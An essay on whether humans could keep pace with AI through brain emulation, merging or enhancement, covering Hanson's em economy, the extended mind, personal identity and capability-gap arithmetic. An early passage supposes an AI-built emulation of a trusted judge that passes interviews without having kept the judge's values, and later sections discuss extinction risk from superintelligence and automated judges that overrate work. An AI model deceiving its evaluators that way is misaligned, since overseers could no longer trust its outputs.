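The estimate of a few decades assumes that humans do most of the research. An AI better than any neuroscientist could trace the connections, design the experiments and write the models much faster. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that the AI would still have to wait for physical steps. Neurons in a dish take one to three months to mature, and researchers would want to test the method on at least one whole mouse before destroying a human brain. Scanning a human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes of a kind that nobody yet makes in such numbers. The essay's most optimistic total is six months, and it describes more than a year as quite likely.

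This helps McKenzie's case, since emulation might follow advanced AI within a year or two instead of decades. But emulations still wouldn't be competitive, because AI would keep improving in the meantime. If its efficiency at some task kept doubling every three months, as *TasteVal* found for choosing experiments, it would be 16 times as efficient after a year. Emulations could catch up only if people stopped or greatly slowed AI progress when AI was capable enough to build them but not much more capable than that. According to the essay, this would take a global moratorium, and there is only about a 1% chance that the world agrees to one and emulations prove useful during it.

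People would also depend on AI to check the result. If an AI built an emulation of a trusted judge, few humans could tell whether the emulation had kept the judge's values. People could interview it and compare it with recordings of the judge, but a good imitation might pass the same tests.

### Hanson and the price of refusing

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson worked out what might follow if emulations ("ems") did come first, or if AI stalled. Employers would keep copying the most productive workers as long as a copy earned more than it cost to run, so wages would fall until they barely covered the hardware. Hanson expected most ems to descend from perhaps a thousand or fewer original humans, and to run typically about a thousand times faster than people. Many would be copies made for a single task and then ended or retired. Ordinary humans would have no jobs, but could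 live well if they owned property.

In such an economy, an em could not keep working eight-hour days for long. Say an em costs $10 an hour to run, or $240 for each day it experiences. If its rivals work 16 hours of that day, they can cover their costs at $15 an hour, and competition pushes the wage down to that. An em that works only eight hours earns $120, half of what it needs. It could live off savings, perhaps at a slower speed to make them last, or stop running. Ems who agree to work longer will make up more and more of the population, even if nobody forces them to. Governments could limit working hours or the number of copies, but an employer could send its ems to a country with looser rules in the time it takes to transfer a file.

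Hanson assumed that people could make only small adjustments to the minds they copied, so his ems remain recognisably human. If larger edits became possible, an em that refused them would face the same penalty as one that refused longer hours. An edit that removed the need for sleep would let an em work 24 hours a day and break even at $10. Each change might be small, but if each replaced a tenth of what was left of the original brain, only about 12% would remain after 20 changes (0.9²⁰).

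Competition with AI would push much harder in the same direction. If AI did the same work for $1 an hour, even the em that never slept would lose $9 an hour. To survive on wages, it would have to replace the slow and expensive parts of its brain with whatever the AI used.

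## Whether humans and AI systems would remain distinct

An em that replaced most of its brain with faster software might keep its job, but it would be unclear whether a human had kept up with AI or had become an AI. Living people could reach the same position by handing more and more of their thinking to machines. McKenzie made a similar point when he suggested that emulation could blur Barnett's division between humans and AI. Whether the division would disappear depends on how one defines it.

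### Three ways of drawing the line

A mind could be classed as human or AI by what it is made of, living cells or computer hardware. It could also be classed by descent, so that a mind is human if it grew out of a human one, or by where the thinking happens, inside someone's head or somewhere else. For most people alive today, the three criteria give the same answer, so nobody has had to choose between them.

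Suppose a translator called Ana moves her thinking to machines in stages. Surgeons first put chips in her skull that do half of it. A data centre later takes over another 40%, then 9% more. Each machine part starts as a copy of the piece of brain it replaces.

| Ana's thinking done by machines | Done by living cells | Descended from Ana's original mind | Done inside her head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
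| 90% | 10% | 100% | 60% |
| 99% | 1% | 100% | 51% |

By the end, Ana is 1% human if measured by her cells, entirely human by descent and about half human by location. Each measure matters for a different purpose. Someone who thinks that only living tissue can feel pain would look at her cells. A court deciding whether she still owns her flat would probably look at descent. Ana herself has good reason to care about location, because whoever runs the data centre can switch off nearly half her mind.

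If the data centre ran a general AI model instead of copies of her brain, the figure for descent would fall too, because that model would have learned from the writing of millions of other people. This case is more realistic, since people can already give tasks to a chatbot and nobody can yet copy a piece of a brain.

### Otto's notebook

Some philosophers think that minds already extend beyond the head. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, use the example of Tetris, a video game about fitting falling shapes together. Players take about 300 milliseconds to turn a shape with a button, including the time to choose the button, and about 1,000 to turn it in their heads, so they press the button partly to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that we should call a process outside the head thinking if we would call it thinking inside the head.

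Clark and Chalmers extend this to beliefs with the example of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is good, recalls the address and walks there too. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. The notebook plays the same part in Otto's life as memory does in hers, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that he also believed it before he looked it up, and that part of his mind is in the notebook.

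Four features of the case support this conclusion:

- Otto rarely acts without the notebook when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He accepts what he reads automatically.
- He consciously accepted each entry at some point in the past, which is why it is there.

Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether the last one is necessary. They thought the internet would probably fail the test for most users.

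An AI assistant easily has the first two features for someone who uses it all day, but the others are harder to satisfy. Otto wrote his own notebook entries, whereas a chatbot mostly produces sentences its user has never seen. Accepting its output automatically is also a bad habit. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls this the main way human-AI teams fail, and concludes that someone who uses a language model well is consulting it, not extending their mind with it.

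This implies that if two people have the same assistant, the one who believes whatever it tells them has the better claim to an extended mind. A tool can therefore be part of someone's mind without being good for them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* prefers Hernández-Orallo and Vold's idea of an "AI extender", which doesn't require users to accept the tool's output automatically and allows that the tool may weaken the ability it extends or manipulate its user. *Doom Researching* (2026) reports that Clark thinks generative AI can extend the mind in principle, but that people will need "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning habits that keep delegation from damaging their own thinking.

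Whether a person and an AI system remain distinct matters most for moral decisions. Erler and Müller discuss a man called Theodore who relies on an AI adviser for such decisions. If the adviser is part of his mind, one could argue that its moral reasoning is authentically his. But if he accepts its conclusions automatically, he may be unable to defend them to anyone he has hurt, and those people would take little comfort from the fact that the reasoning took place in his extended mind.

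### A part of the mind that a company can change

Clark and Chalmers asked whether Otto would believe a new entry that someone else had slipped into his notebook, and left the question open. They argued that the possibility of tampering doesn't disqualify the notebook, since a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain. But a surgeon needs Inga's consent and would rarely operate, whereas an AI company can replace a model overnight and leave its users with an assistant that reasons differently. A model is much more plausibly part of someone's mind if it runs on their own computer and changes only when they decide.

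*The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) turns this objection into a demand that companies should justify changes to their AI systems in proportion to the disruption. If people think with a system, changing it alters the conditions under which they think. The argument works even if the system only supports a person's thinking without being part of it. The paper adds that users can often provide evidence the company lacks about whether a system is helping them or making them harmfully dependent. Users can say how a system fits into their lives, but they are less reliable about how they use it, as Contractor and Reyes found when they compared students' accounts with the chat logs.

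Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, argue that developers should model AI as part of its user. Safety would then come from the way person and machine regulate each other, rather than from outside control of the machine. They recognise that people might slide into "cognitive surrender" and stop judging for themselves. One measure they propose of how closely a person and an AI are joined is mutual information, or how much can be inferred about the decisions of one from those of the other. But mutual information would be equally high whether the AI had learned the person's tastes or the person was copying the AI. Their other proposal, to measure how far people's conclusions depart from the AI's suggestions, would be better at detecting surrender.

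Counting an AI system as part of a person's mind also does nothing to reduce the person's dependence on it. Clark and Chalmers themselves note that removing the external part would lower a person's competence, just as removing part of the brain would. The person would lose the same abilities whether we called it a service failure or a brain injury.

### Forecasts of a merger

In *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil (2005) predicts that "there will be no distinction" between human and machine after what he calls the Singularity. He divides the history of the universe into six stages, and the fifth, the merger of human intelligence with technology, leads to the Singularity. He thinks our species will remain human in that it tries to extend its physical and mental reach. This makes the forecast very hard to refute, because almost anything our technology turned into would count as a further extension of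 that reach.

In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil predicts that people will connect the upper layers of the cortex to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. He expects the machine part of their minds to soon have thousands of times the capacity of the living part, and their total capacity to have grown many millions of times by 2045. He concludes that AI will be "an extension of ourselves" rather than a competitor.

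The people Kurzweil describes would come to think mostly with machines, but by a different route from Ana. She moved her thinking to machines, so her living cells did less and less of it. A brain that kept all its capacity and gained 99 times as much from machines would also supply only 1% of the total. That is a more attractive prospect, but it requires an interface that can write to the brain far better than any existing device. Investors are interested, and Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* reports that Merge Labs launched with $252 million.

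In his 2017 essay, also called *The Merge*, Altman wrote that the merge had already started, because our phones tell us what to do, social media feeds determine how we feel and search engines decide what we think. He thought it could continue through electrodes in the brain, or "we could all just become really close friends with a chatbot". According to Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Altman has called uploading our brains to the cloud "the full-on-crazy version" of the merge and said he would love it.

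Altman uses "merge" to cover both a friendship and the replacement of the brain, which makes the word too broad to explain much. His early examples are cases of machines influencing people, and calling this "merging" makes it sound better than it is. Close friends still have separate minds, and being unable to ignore a phone is a habit. Altman admits that he became "extremely addicted to the internet" until he made a real effort to fight it. If this was an early stage of the merge he calls our best hope, he seems to have resisted it.

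Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, wrote a more careful version in 2024. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* treats merging with AI as a spectrum that may need no surgery. His main precedent is writing, which let people examine their own thoughts and follow longer chains of reasoning than memory allowed. He called his earphones, which sampled the noise around him many times a second and remixed it, a co-producer of the film in his mind. Future devices might read brain activity well enough to draw on tacit knowledge that people can't write down.

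Writing is the best example anyone has offered because it changed human thought profoundly, but it left people clearly distinct from the technology. It also never competed with its users, since a page contains only the ideas that someone put there. Ball admits that "we have no idea" whether any of these technologies would let people keep pace with AI. He supports them because he fears that humans will lose their primacy if they don't try.

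### Machines that take after people

AI has also become more like humans. A language model learns facts from human writing, but also habits such as apologising, joking and hedging. People give it roles that only people used to fill, including tutor, colleague and friend. *The synthetic position* contrasts this with the internet, which let a person hear from many more people, whereas a chatbot produces the replies itself.

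Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, note that people credit these systems with emotions and consciousness, often against expert opinion. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes a passage in which Chalmers reports receiving hundreds of emails from people who had talked to a model over a long period. The emails are evidence that the systems' resemblance to humans is convincing, but they are weak evidence of experience, because a system that learned from people's descriptions of their feelings would produce similar descriptions whether or not it had any feelings.

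Whether AI is distinct from humans depends on the criterion. AI is related to us by descent, though unusually, since it descends from millions of people, but it has come no closer to us in what it is made of. An AI can also become more human in manner while its abilities move further from ours. In August, for example, Sumner could direct a Claude model in everyday English while it found a proof far beyond Sumner's own mathematics.

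### Replacing the brain piece by piece

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, argues that people who moved their thinking completely to machines would still have experiences, provided that the machines reproduced the workings of their brains exactly.

He imagines replacing a brain one component at a time, with each new component responding to its neighbours just as the old one did. The person would then behave exactly as before throughout, and would go on claiming to be conscious. Chalmers sees three possibilities for what happens to their experience:

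- It vanishes suddenly. The switch would then have to come with a single component. If that component were large, one could replace it in smaller steps and ask again, until the loss of all experience turned on one neuron or less, which is very hard to believe.
- It fades. At some stage the person would see only in black and white, say, while insisting that the colours were as bright as ever. They would be thinking clearly and yet be badly wrong about their own experience.
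- It stays. Chalmers considers this by far the most plausible, and if it is right, the fully replaced brain is conscious too.

He concludes that consciousness depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of. He thinks simulated consciousness would still be consciousness, just as a simulated computer is still a computer, unlike a simulated rainstorm, which isn't wet.

Biological theorists of consciousness hold that it is essentially biological, so no machine can have it. Chalmers replies that nobody knows how either neurons or silicon could produce experience, and that we know of no difference in principle that would let only neurons do it.

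The biological side has a better answer than Chalmers allows. In his thought experiment, every replacement part produces the same output as the original, so the person would report no change whether experience stayed or faded. The reports therefore can't be evidence for either. His argument rests on his judgement that nobody could be so mistaken about their own experience. That is reasonable for ordinary people, but less so for someone who has had half their brain replaced with parts of an entirely new kind. He grants that it is logically possible for the process to turn everyone into "zombies", who behave normally and experience nothing. He also assumes that a computer can reproduce what each part of the brain does, which may be false.

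### Whether it would still be the same person

Even if the replaced brain is conscious, it might belong to someone else. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him down to the last molecule and has the same experiences. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead.

In Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider discusses the novel *Mindscan*, in which Jake Sullivan, who has a brain tumour, pays a company to transfer his mind to an android. After the scan, he is still lying in the machine with the tumour, while the android leaves with a copy of his mind. Both have the same memories and feel like Jake, but they are two people, so having the right pattern of mind can't be enough to make someone Jake. Schneider considers adding a requirement that a person follow a continuous path through space and time, which only the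 man with the tumour meets. By that standard, uploading creates a replacement for the customer, even if the scan destroys the original brain and so kills the customer.

Chalmers presents an equally strong argument for the other side. Suppose that doctors replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with a perfect substitute. It is hard to believe that any one month's change could kill him, and if none does, he is still the original Dave after 100 months, when he has no living brain left. Now suppose the whole process takes hours, minutes or even seconds. If Dave survives at each of these speeds, it is hard to say why he would die if the doctors replaced everything at once.

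The two arguments can't both be right about instant replacement. One possible answer is that survival comes in degrees, so Dave fades away over the 100 months. Another, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is that a person can split in two, so Jake survives in both bodies even though he is identical to neither. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive if a teleporter destroyed them and rebuilt them from new matter, and 31% thought the person would die. Chalmers leans towards survival but would hesitate to try instant uploading. He would be happy to upload gradually.

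His case for gradual replacement covers only parts that do exactly what the old ones did, and such parts do not make anyone more intelligent. To compete with AI, Dave would need parts that did something different. Schneider warns that "after too many changes, the person who remains may not even be you", and that people might end their lives without noticing. Schneider and Turner (2020), in *Could You Merge with AI?*, therefore argue that radical enhancement could fail on philosophical grounds even if it were medically safe.

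Chalmers thinks that someone could survive even a complete redesign if each stage were psychologically continuous with the one before. Ordinary life supports this view, since we consider a woman of 60 the same person she was at six, even though she may share few opinions, skills or memories with that girl. But growing up isn't meant to make her competitive with software that improves every few months, as a brain emulation's edits might be. An emulation that has accepted 20 edits and kept 12% of its original brain may have been psychologically continuous at every step. Whether it is still the original person depends partly on how much similarity that person wanted to keep, which they would have to decide before the edits began to change what they wanted.

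### What people want to keep

In 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Scott Alexander starts from this quarrel in *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) and says he could take either side, depending on what the digital life was like. People who say they want a human future may want to preserve quite different things.

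Some people want human bodies to be preserved, so they would object to Ana's first operation. Others care about persons, so they would want Ana herself to survive and remain separate from everyone else. Alexander would be more willing to accept AI as humanity's successor if it consisted of distinct individuals. But even humans could stop being distinct individuals if they merged. FAI's *The Merge We’re Not Ready For* (2026) points to science fiction in which couples fuse into one being, and suggests that advanced technology could make people want to combine instead of multiply. Torres expects uploaded people to share memories until they dissolve into a hive mind. That is possible, but people who were able to share memories wouldn't have to.

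Someone who mainly cares about human values, such as curiosity or a love of art, might be content with machines that had them. In Alexander's optimistic story, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, make art that we couldn't follow and remember humans fondly. He worries that a machine built for a single goal would still study physics, because physics is useful, but would have no reason to make music. If only a few ways of processing information produce conscious experience, a galaxy full of brilliant machines could also contain no one to enjoy it, which Alexander thinks might be a total loss.

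He also cares how the change happens. If aliens wiser than us came to kill us and take the Earth, he would want humans to win, because a being that takes life and property by force is less admirable than it thinks. He would most readily accept AI replacing us if it didn't want to do so by force.

### Unequal minds without a clear line between them

People could preserve all of these things and still fall far behind AI, as they might in a comfortable retirement. The line between humans and AI could also disappear without the capability gap closing. Suppose there were a row of 100 minds, ranging from a person with no technology to the best AI, with every kind of hybrid in between. If each were 10% more capable than the one before, the differences between neighbours would be too small for anyone to say where the humans stop, but the last mind would be about 12,500 times as capable as the first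 (1.1⁹⁹).

The reverse can happen too. In 1997 Kasparov and Deep Blue were closely matched at chess, and nobody had any trouble telling them apart.

Even if McKenzie is right that emulation would blur the division, that gives Barnett no reason to expect humans to compete. Kurzweil's merger has the same weakness. If the machine part of a mind has 1,000 times the capacity of the living part, the whole has only 0.1% more capacity than the machine alone. The person would have to contribute something that extra computing could not. Alexander doubts that they would, because he expects that by the time anyone can build such a mind, the human part will no longer help, just as humans no longer help computers at chess. He thinks a few rich eccentrics may merge with AI anyway, which will leave them "slightly less far behind the AIs than everyone else".

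## Whether the gap would persist after enhancement

People who enhanced their brains would still be competing with AI that kept improving. For the capability gap to close, human ability would have to grow faster than AI's for long enough to catch up, or AI would have to stop improving.

### How fast each side improves

The Remote Labor Index tests how much paid freelance work AI agents can do. Its 240 real projects come from 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, and represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the AI succeeds if its version is at least as good. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5,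 which Anthropic released in June 2026. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, more than 16 times the best rate 13 months earlier.

AI has also become better at research on AI. Jaffe and Sherburn found in *TasteVal* that models' efficiency at choosing experiments has doubled every three months since December 2025. Before that, it took 14 months to double.

Human enhancement is slow because it depends on clinical trials or on new generations being born. Neuralink took 34 months to go from its first implant to clearance for its pivotal trial, which concerns paralysis, not intelligence. Embryo selection is slower still. If every couple chose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ out of ten, and each generation gained as much as the first, average IQ would rise by about 6 points every 25 years.

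Rates of improvement in IQ points and in freelance projects have no common scale, so it is easier to compare how often AI developers and geneticists can try again. Anthropic released three versions of Claude Fable between June and November 2026 and could learn from each before releasing the next. Geneticists who wanted to see how enhanced children performed at work before improving their method would get one attempt every 25 years.

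A doubling time also roughly shows how long an enhancement would keep someone ahead. Suppose a researcher and an AI are equally good today, and an enhancement multiplies the researcher's ability by m. If the AI's ability doubles every d months, it catches up after d × log₂ m months. The table uses the three-month figure and a slower one of 14.6 months, the time Jaffe and Sherburn found models take to double the quality of their final results.

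| Enhancement multiplies ability by | Lead lasts, if AI doubles every 3 months | Lead lasts, if AI doubles every 14.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 months | 9 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 15 months |
| 10 | 10 months | 4 years |
| 100 | 20 months | 8 years |

In the table, the enhancement arrives immediately, which favors the researcher. If it took five years to arrive, the AI would by then be about 17 times as capable as it is now, even at the slower rate, and the enhancement would have to make up for that growth before it put anyone ahead.

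### What the trends leave out

Neither AI trend can continue indefinitely. A success rate of 41.3% cannot triple, because it cannot exceed 100%, and once AI matched professionals on every project, the index could not measure any further improvement. Part of the rise also came from outside the models, because the Center for AI Safety gave its newer agents over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours for each project and a second AI agent to criticise their work.

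On TasteVal, models are reaching a given result with much less computing power, but the quality of their final results is rising at the same pace as in 2023. The tasks also provide a quick, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half or more, though with so few tasks this could be chance.

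None of the 540 final submissions by AI models contained a component that was new to the research literature, and none of the human experts' submissions did either. The tasks gave neither side much chance to show originality, so they are a poor test of whether enhanced humans could contribute it.

Some abilities are hard to measure. Anthropic built a test of research judgement from experienced researchers' choices between pairs of proposals, and estimates that other researchers would agree with the official answers only 77% of the time. AI's progress is hard to track when experts dispute the standard. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Scores can also rise while models still fall short of an employer's standard, as Hong found at Epoch AI.

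These gaps in the evidence make it uncertain how far ahead AI is, but they do little to support the case for enhancement, because there is no trend of enhancement raising adult intelligence.

### The limit set by the slowest part

A person working with AI could in theory share in all its progress. The difficulty is that the person's own steps take as long as ever. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as much as the remaining parts allow. Applied to a hybrid of person and AI, Amdahl's law is

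speed-up = 1 / (h/e + (1 − h)/k)

Here h is the share of the original working time that the human steps took, e is how many times faster the human has become, and k is how many times faster the AI does the rest.

Suppose a person's steps take 5% of the time a job requires, and AI does everything else 1,000 times faster. This human-AI hybrid finishes about 20 times faster than before, because the person's steps now take up almost all the time. If the person also thinks ten times faster, the hybrid finishes about 168 times faster than before. An AI that could do the person's steps equally well at its usual pace would finish 1,000 times faster, or about six times as fast as the hybrid. For the hybrid to reach half that AI's speed, the person would have to think about 48 times faster.

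| Human share of the original job | Speed-up with an ordinary person | Speed-up with a person who thinks ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 168 |
| 0.5% | 167 | 669 |
| 0.05% | 667 | 953 |

Removing nine-tenths of the human's steps from a human-AI hybrid speeds it up almost exactly as much as making the human think ten times faster. A company can remove steps by changing its software, but nobody knows how to make a living person think ten times faster, so a company that wanted speed would cut the human's share of the work. Each cut brings the hybrid closer to the AI's speed only because the human does less.

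Some parts of a job are also slow when AI works alone. If half of a job is something other than coding, faster coding can at most double the output. This simple case of Amdahl's law comes from the discussion of an analysis of AI's effect on research at Anthropic, published by Thomas Kwa of the AI evaluation organisation METR.

METR's investigation of Anthropic suggests how strong this effect is in AI research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining the company and estimated that it is improving its models at about twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence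 METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers would have to work about ten times faster to double the pace of AI progress. Researchers improve only the software, and models also get better through larger training runs, so software progress would have to speed up by perhaps two to three times. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and its growth has not sped up. If labour and computing power matter about equally, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because each new idea is harder to find than the last.

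Waiting for physical processes slows enhanced people and AI alike, which narrows the gap in results. Suppose a fifth of a biology project is spent waiting for cells to grow, human steps take 5%, and AI does the remaining 75% a thousand times faster. AI alone would finish the project 5 times faster than before, and a hybrid that includes an ordinary person would finish it 4 times faster. Keeping a person involved slows work done entirely on computers the most, and has far less effect where everyone has to wait for the physical world.

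### Reasons to expect a lasting gap

*Comment on 'We have to upgrade'* (Shulman, 2023) gives the shortest estimate, that the available enhancements would not let people keep up with human-level AI "for more than a few weeks or months". By then AI would be speeding up its own development while brains stayed much the same, so a cyborg would soon effectively be an AI system. The estimate depends on how fast AI improves once it reaches human level. If its ability doubled every three months, a modest enhancement would let people keep up for only months, but if it doubled every 14.6 months, the same enhancement might last a year or more.

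Shulman made an exception for emulations, which people could gradually enhance into vast minds descended from human ones. He also thought brain-computer interfaces might have uses other than keeping up with AI, such as letting American and Chinese leaders verify that they were telling each other the truth about an AI treaty.

Nick Bostrom argues in The Conversation that, regardless of the speed of progress, the ultimate limits of machines "far exceed those of a biological cortex however far enhanced". Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second and have to fit inside a skull, while chips switch billions of times a second and can fill a building. But an ultimate limit is little guide to the next few decades, and the cortex's limit would no longer apply to a person who moved to a computer.

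Bostrom adds that if people were enhanced, machines would overtake them sooner, because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. He still favours enhancement because he would prefer more competent people to manage the transition, even if it came sooner. People who want enhancement in order to keep up have more reason to worry, because the first enhanced researchers might widen the gap if they took jobs at AI companies.

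Yudkowsky and Soares compare enhanced humans to horses in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car is possible in principle, but nobody could have built one in time to compete with the Model T, the mass-market car of 1908, even with a head start of up to twenty years. They reason that it is easier to build a fast machine from scratch than to rebuild an animal that nobody designed.

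Replacing a biological system with a machine is not always better than improving it. People have been improving wheat for thousands of years and still rely on it, because breeding a better plant has proved far cheaper than manufacturing starch in a factory. The analogy with horses and cars fits thinking better, because the rival machine already exists and is improving quickly. But the analogy omits the possibility that AI could help people redesign the brain, which cars never did for horses.

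Competition is a further reason, which applies even if enhancement works. According to an article in The Conversation on Musk's proposal to merge with AI, people might be useful in such a system at first, but there may be less reason to include them as the technology improves. Suppose two firms design computer chips, and one requires an enhanced engineer to approve each stage. At the speeds worked out above, that firm finishes 168 designs in the time its rival finishes 1,000, and it will lose its customers unless its designs are much better.

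This argument assumes that buyers care about speed and price, and that the engineer adds too little to be worth the wait. Both assumptions are doubtful in some kinds of work. People do not choose a court for its speed, for example. But unless a law required every firm to include the same human step, a firm that wanted to keep people involved would probably not be able to do so for long.

### Ways the gap could close

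AI might run into a ceiling, and some tasks certainly have one. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. Running the same experiment again gives a slightly different score, so no mind, however intelligent, could predict them perfectly. The models had already covered half the distance between a naive guess and that limit, and on the current trend they would cover 90% of it by October 2030. An enhanced person who also reached the limit would match AI at that task, except in speed and cost.

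Closing the gap in general is much harder, because AI would have to stall at a level that enhanced people could reach and stay there until they reached it. If the first greatly enhanced researchers start work between 2060 and 2075, the stall would have to last for decades. Ideas get harder to find, as Cotra's calculation assumes, but that has not stopped AI's progress yet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. METR could have missed a limit further ahead. But enhancement also has diminishing returns, so a general slowdown in discovery would not favour humans.

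Superintelligent AI might also enhance people. It might discover how the brain stores knowledge, or develop brain emulation within a year or two. This answers the objection that enhancement research is too slow, but to close the gap, the AI would also have to be willing to raise people to its own level, or obey someone who wanted it to. It would then have to stop improving itself, or improve everyone else at the same rate while preserving who they were. People might keep the abilities it gave them, but they would depend on it for further upgrades.

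In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be understood. He reasons partly from computers. Given enough memory and time, a home computer from 1985 could run any program that runs in a modern data centre, and no more advanced kind of computer can do things that ordinary ones can't do in principle. Deutsch thinks the same is true of minds that can create explanations. If he is right, AI could surpass people only in speed and memory, and people could use technology to increase both.

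Deutsch has to assume that human creativity is universal in this sense, which nobody has proved. Dogs can't learn calculus however long they live, and there might be minds as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. He would reply that dogs are not universal explainers, and that no mind could explain more than a universal explainer can. Even if he is right, differences in speed and memory are enough to create an enormous gap, as they do between a computer from 1985 and a modern one, though both are universal computers.

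The proof of the Riemann hypothesis illustrates both sides. At one line every ten seconds, for eight hours a day and 250 days a year, a person would need almost 24 years to read its 17 million lines. The shortened version, of about 76,000 lines, would take just over five weeks at the same pace. Reading code is not the same as understanding it, but the original limit was on time, as Deutsch would predict. However, researchers need time to shorten such results, and AI could produce new ones faster than anyone could understand them.

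Finally, societies could slow AI down while they enhance people. This is the only proposal that changes both rates of improvement, but slowing AI would not close the gap by itself. If a treaty slowed AI until it took ten years to double in ability, enhanced people would have to double theirs in less than ten years to narrow the gap. If AI stopped improving completely, any human improvement would narrow it. Even then, enhanced people would have a long way to go, because AI is already better than the best mathematicians at finding proofs.

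Yudkowsky and Soares support halting AI development, but they do not expect a halt to let enhanced humans match AI. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they propose making researchers one or two steps smarter than Albert Einstein or John von Neumann, so they could work out how to make superintelligence safe. They think this work would take many enhanced researchers years or decades. They want the AI companies shut down first, because they think superintelligence would otherwise be built before the researchers finished.

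It is hardest to believe that rival countries would keep to a halt for so long. Progress in chips and algorithms would have to stop too, or AI would leap ahead when the halt ended. A government that suspected another of cheating would be tempted to restart its own programme. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the alternative is extinction, and that people should attempt something very difficult if every easier option would kill them. Someone who believes that danger is real has good reason to support a halt, whether or not enhancement ever works.

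### Gaps between people

Enhancement could leave the gap between humans and AI almost unchanged while creating a large gap among humans. Suppose an ordinary person scores 1 on some scale of ability, an enhanced person 10 and the best AI 1,000. The enhanced person is ten times as capable as an ordinary person, but has closed less than 1% of the gap with the AI.

How much enhanced people would harm their unenhanced neighbours depends on what the two groups compete for. If AI did nearly all paid work, extra ability might earn an enhanced person very little. But enhanced people would be the obvious candidates for supervising AI and for the few roles that societies still kept for humans, such as judge or minister.

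Access to AI could also divide people. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, but organisations have to apply for Mythos. A biologist with Mythos may therefore be able to do things that an equally good biologist without it can't. Still, software is much easier to share than brain enhancements. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per unit of text than the version Anthropic released ten weeks earlier, and a company can offer it to millions of people at once, while each brain implant requires a separate operation.

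Genetic methods would also divide people by age if the techniques kept improving. A child conceived in 2040 would have advantages over a sister conceived in 2030, who could do nothing to catch up because she could not replace her genes.

### How much understanding people need

Matching AI's abilities may be the wrong goal. To benefit from AI's advice without simply obeying it, people need to tell good advice from bad, which can take much less ability than producing the advice. Most people can check a completed sudoku in a minute, including many who could not have solved it.

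Checking can also be nearly as hard as doing the work. In one project from the Remote Labor Index, a client wanted a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator and a crude 3D model that did not match it. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its shape.

People can't easily hand the judging to another AI either. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its pass rate on older models' work matched that of human judges. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while humans passed 6.25%. The automated judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it was useful for comparing them, but a client who trusted it would have accepted many bad projects that unenhanced human judges rejected.

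Yudkowsky and Soares set a higher standard for advice on making superintelligence safe, because people may not survive a mistake. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who could not tell whether they knew how to make gold or only felt that they did. They want enhancement to produce people who know when they are wrong. That is a more modest aim than matching a superintelligence, but it is uncertain whether greater intelligence would achieve it, since Isaac Newton was highly intelligent and still spent decades on alchemy.

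For most decisions, people can learn from the results. A town that follows AI's advice on bus routes will find out within weeks whether the buses are late, and can restore the old routes if they are. It does not need to understand how the AI chose the new ones. People need to understand the advice before acting on it when they could not undo the decision, as with giving AI control of weapons.

People need time as well as understanding to judge an AI's advice. A parliament that spent a month examining advice on a new power station would lose little, since the station takes years to build. In a cyberattack that is over in minutes, the same parliament would have no time to examine the advice, however well its members understood computers. It would have to decide in advance what the AI may do.
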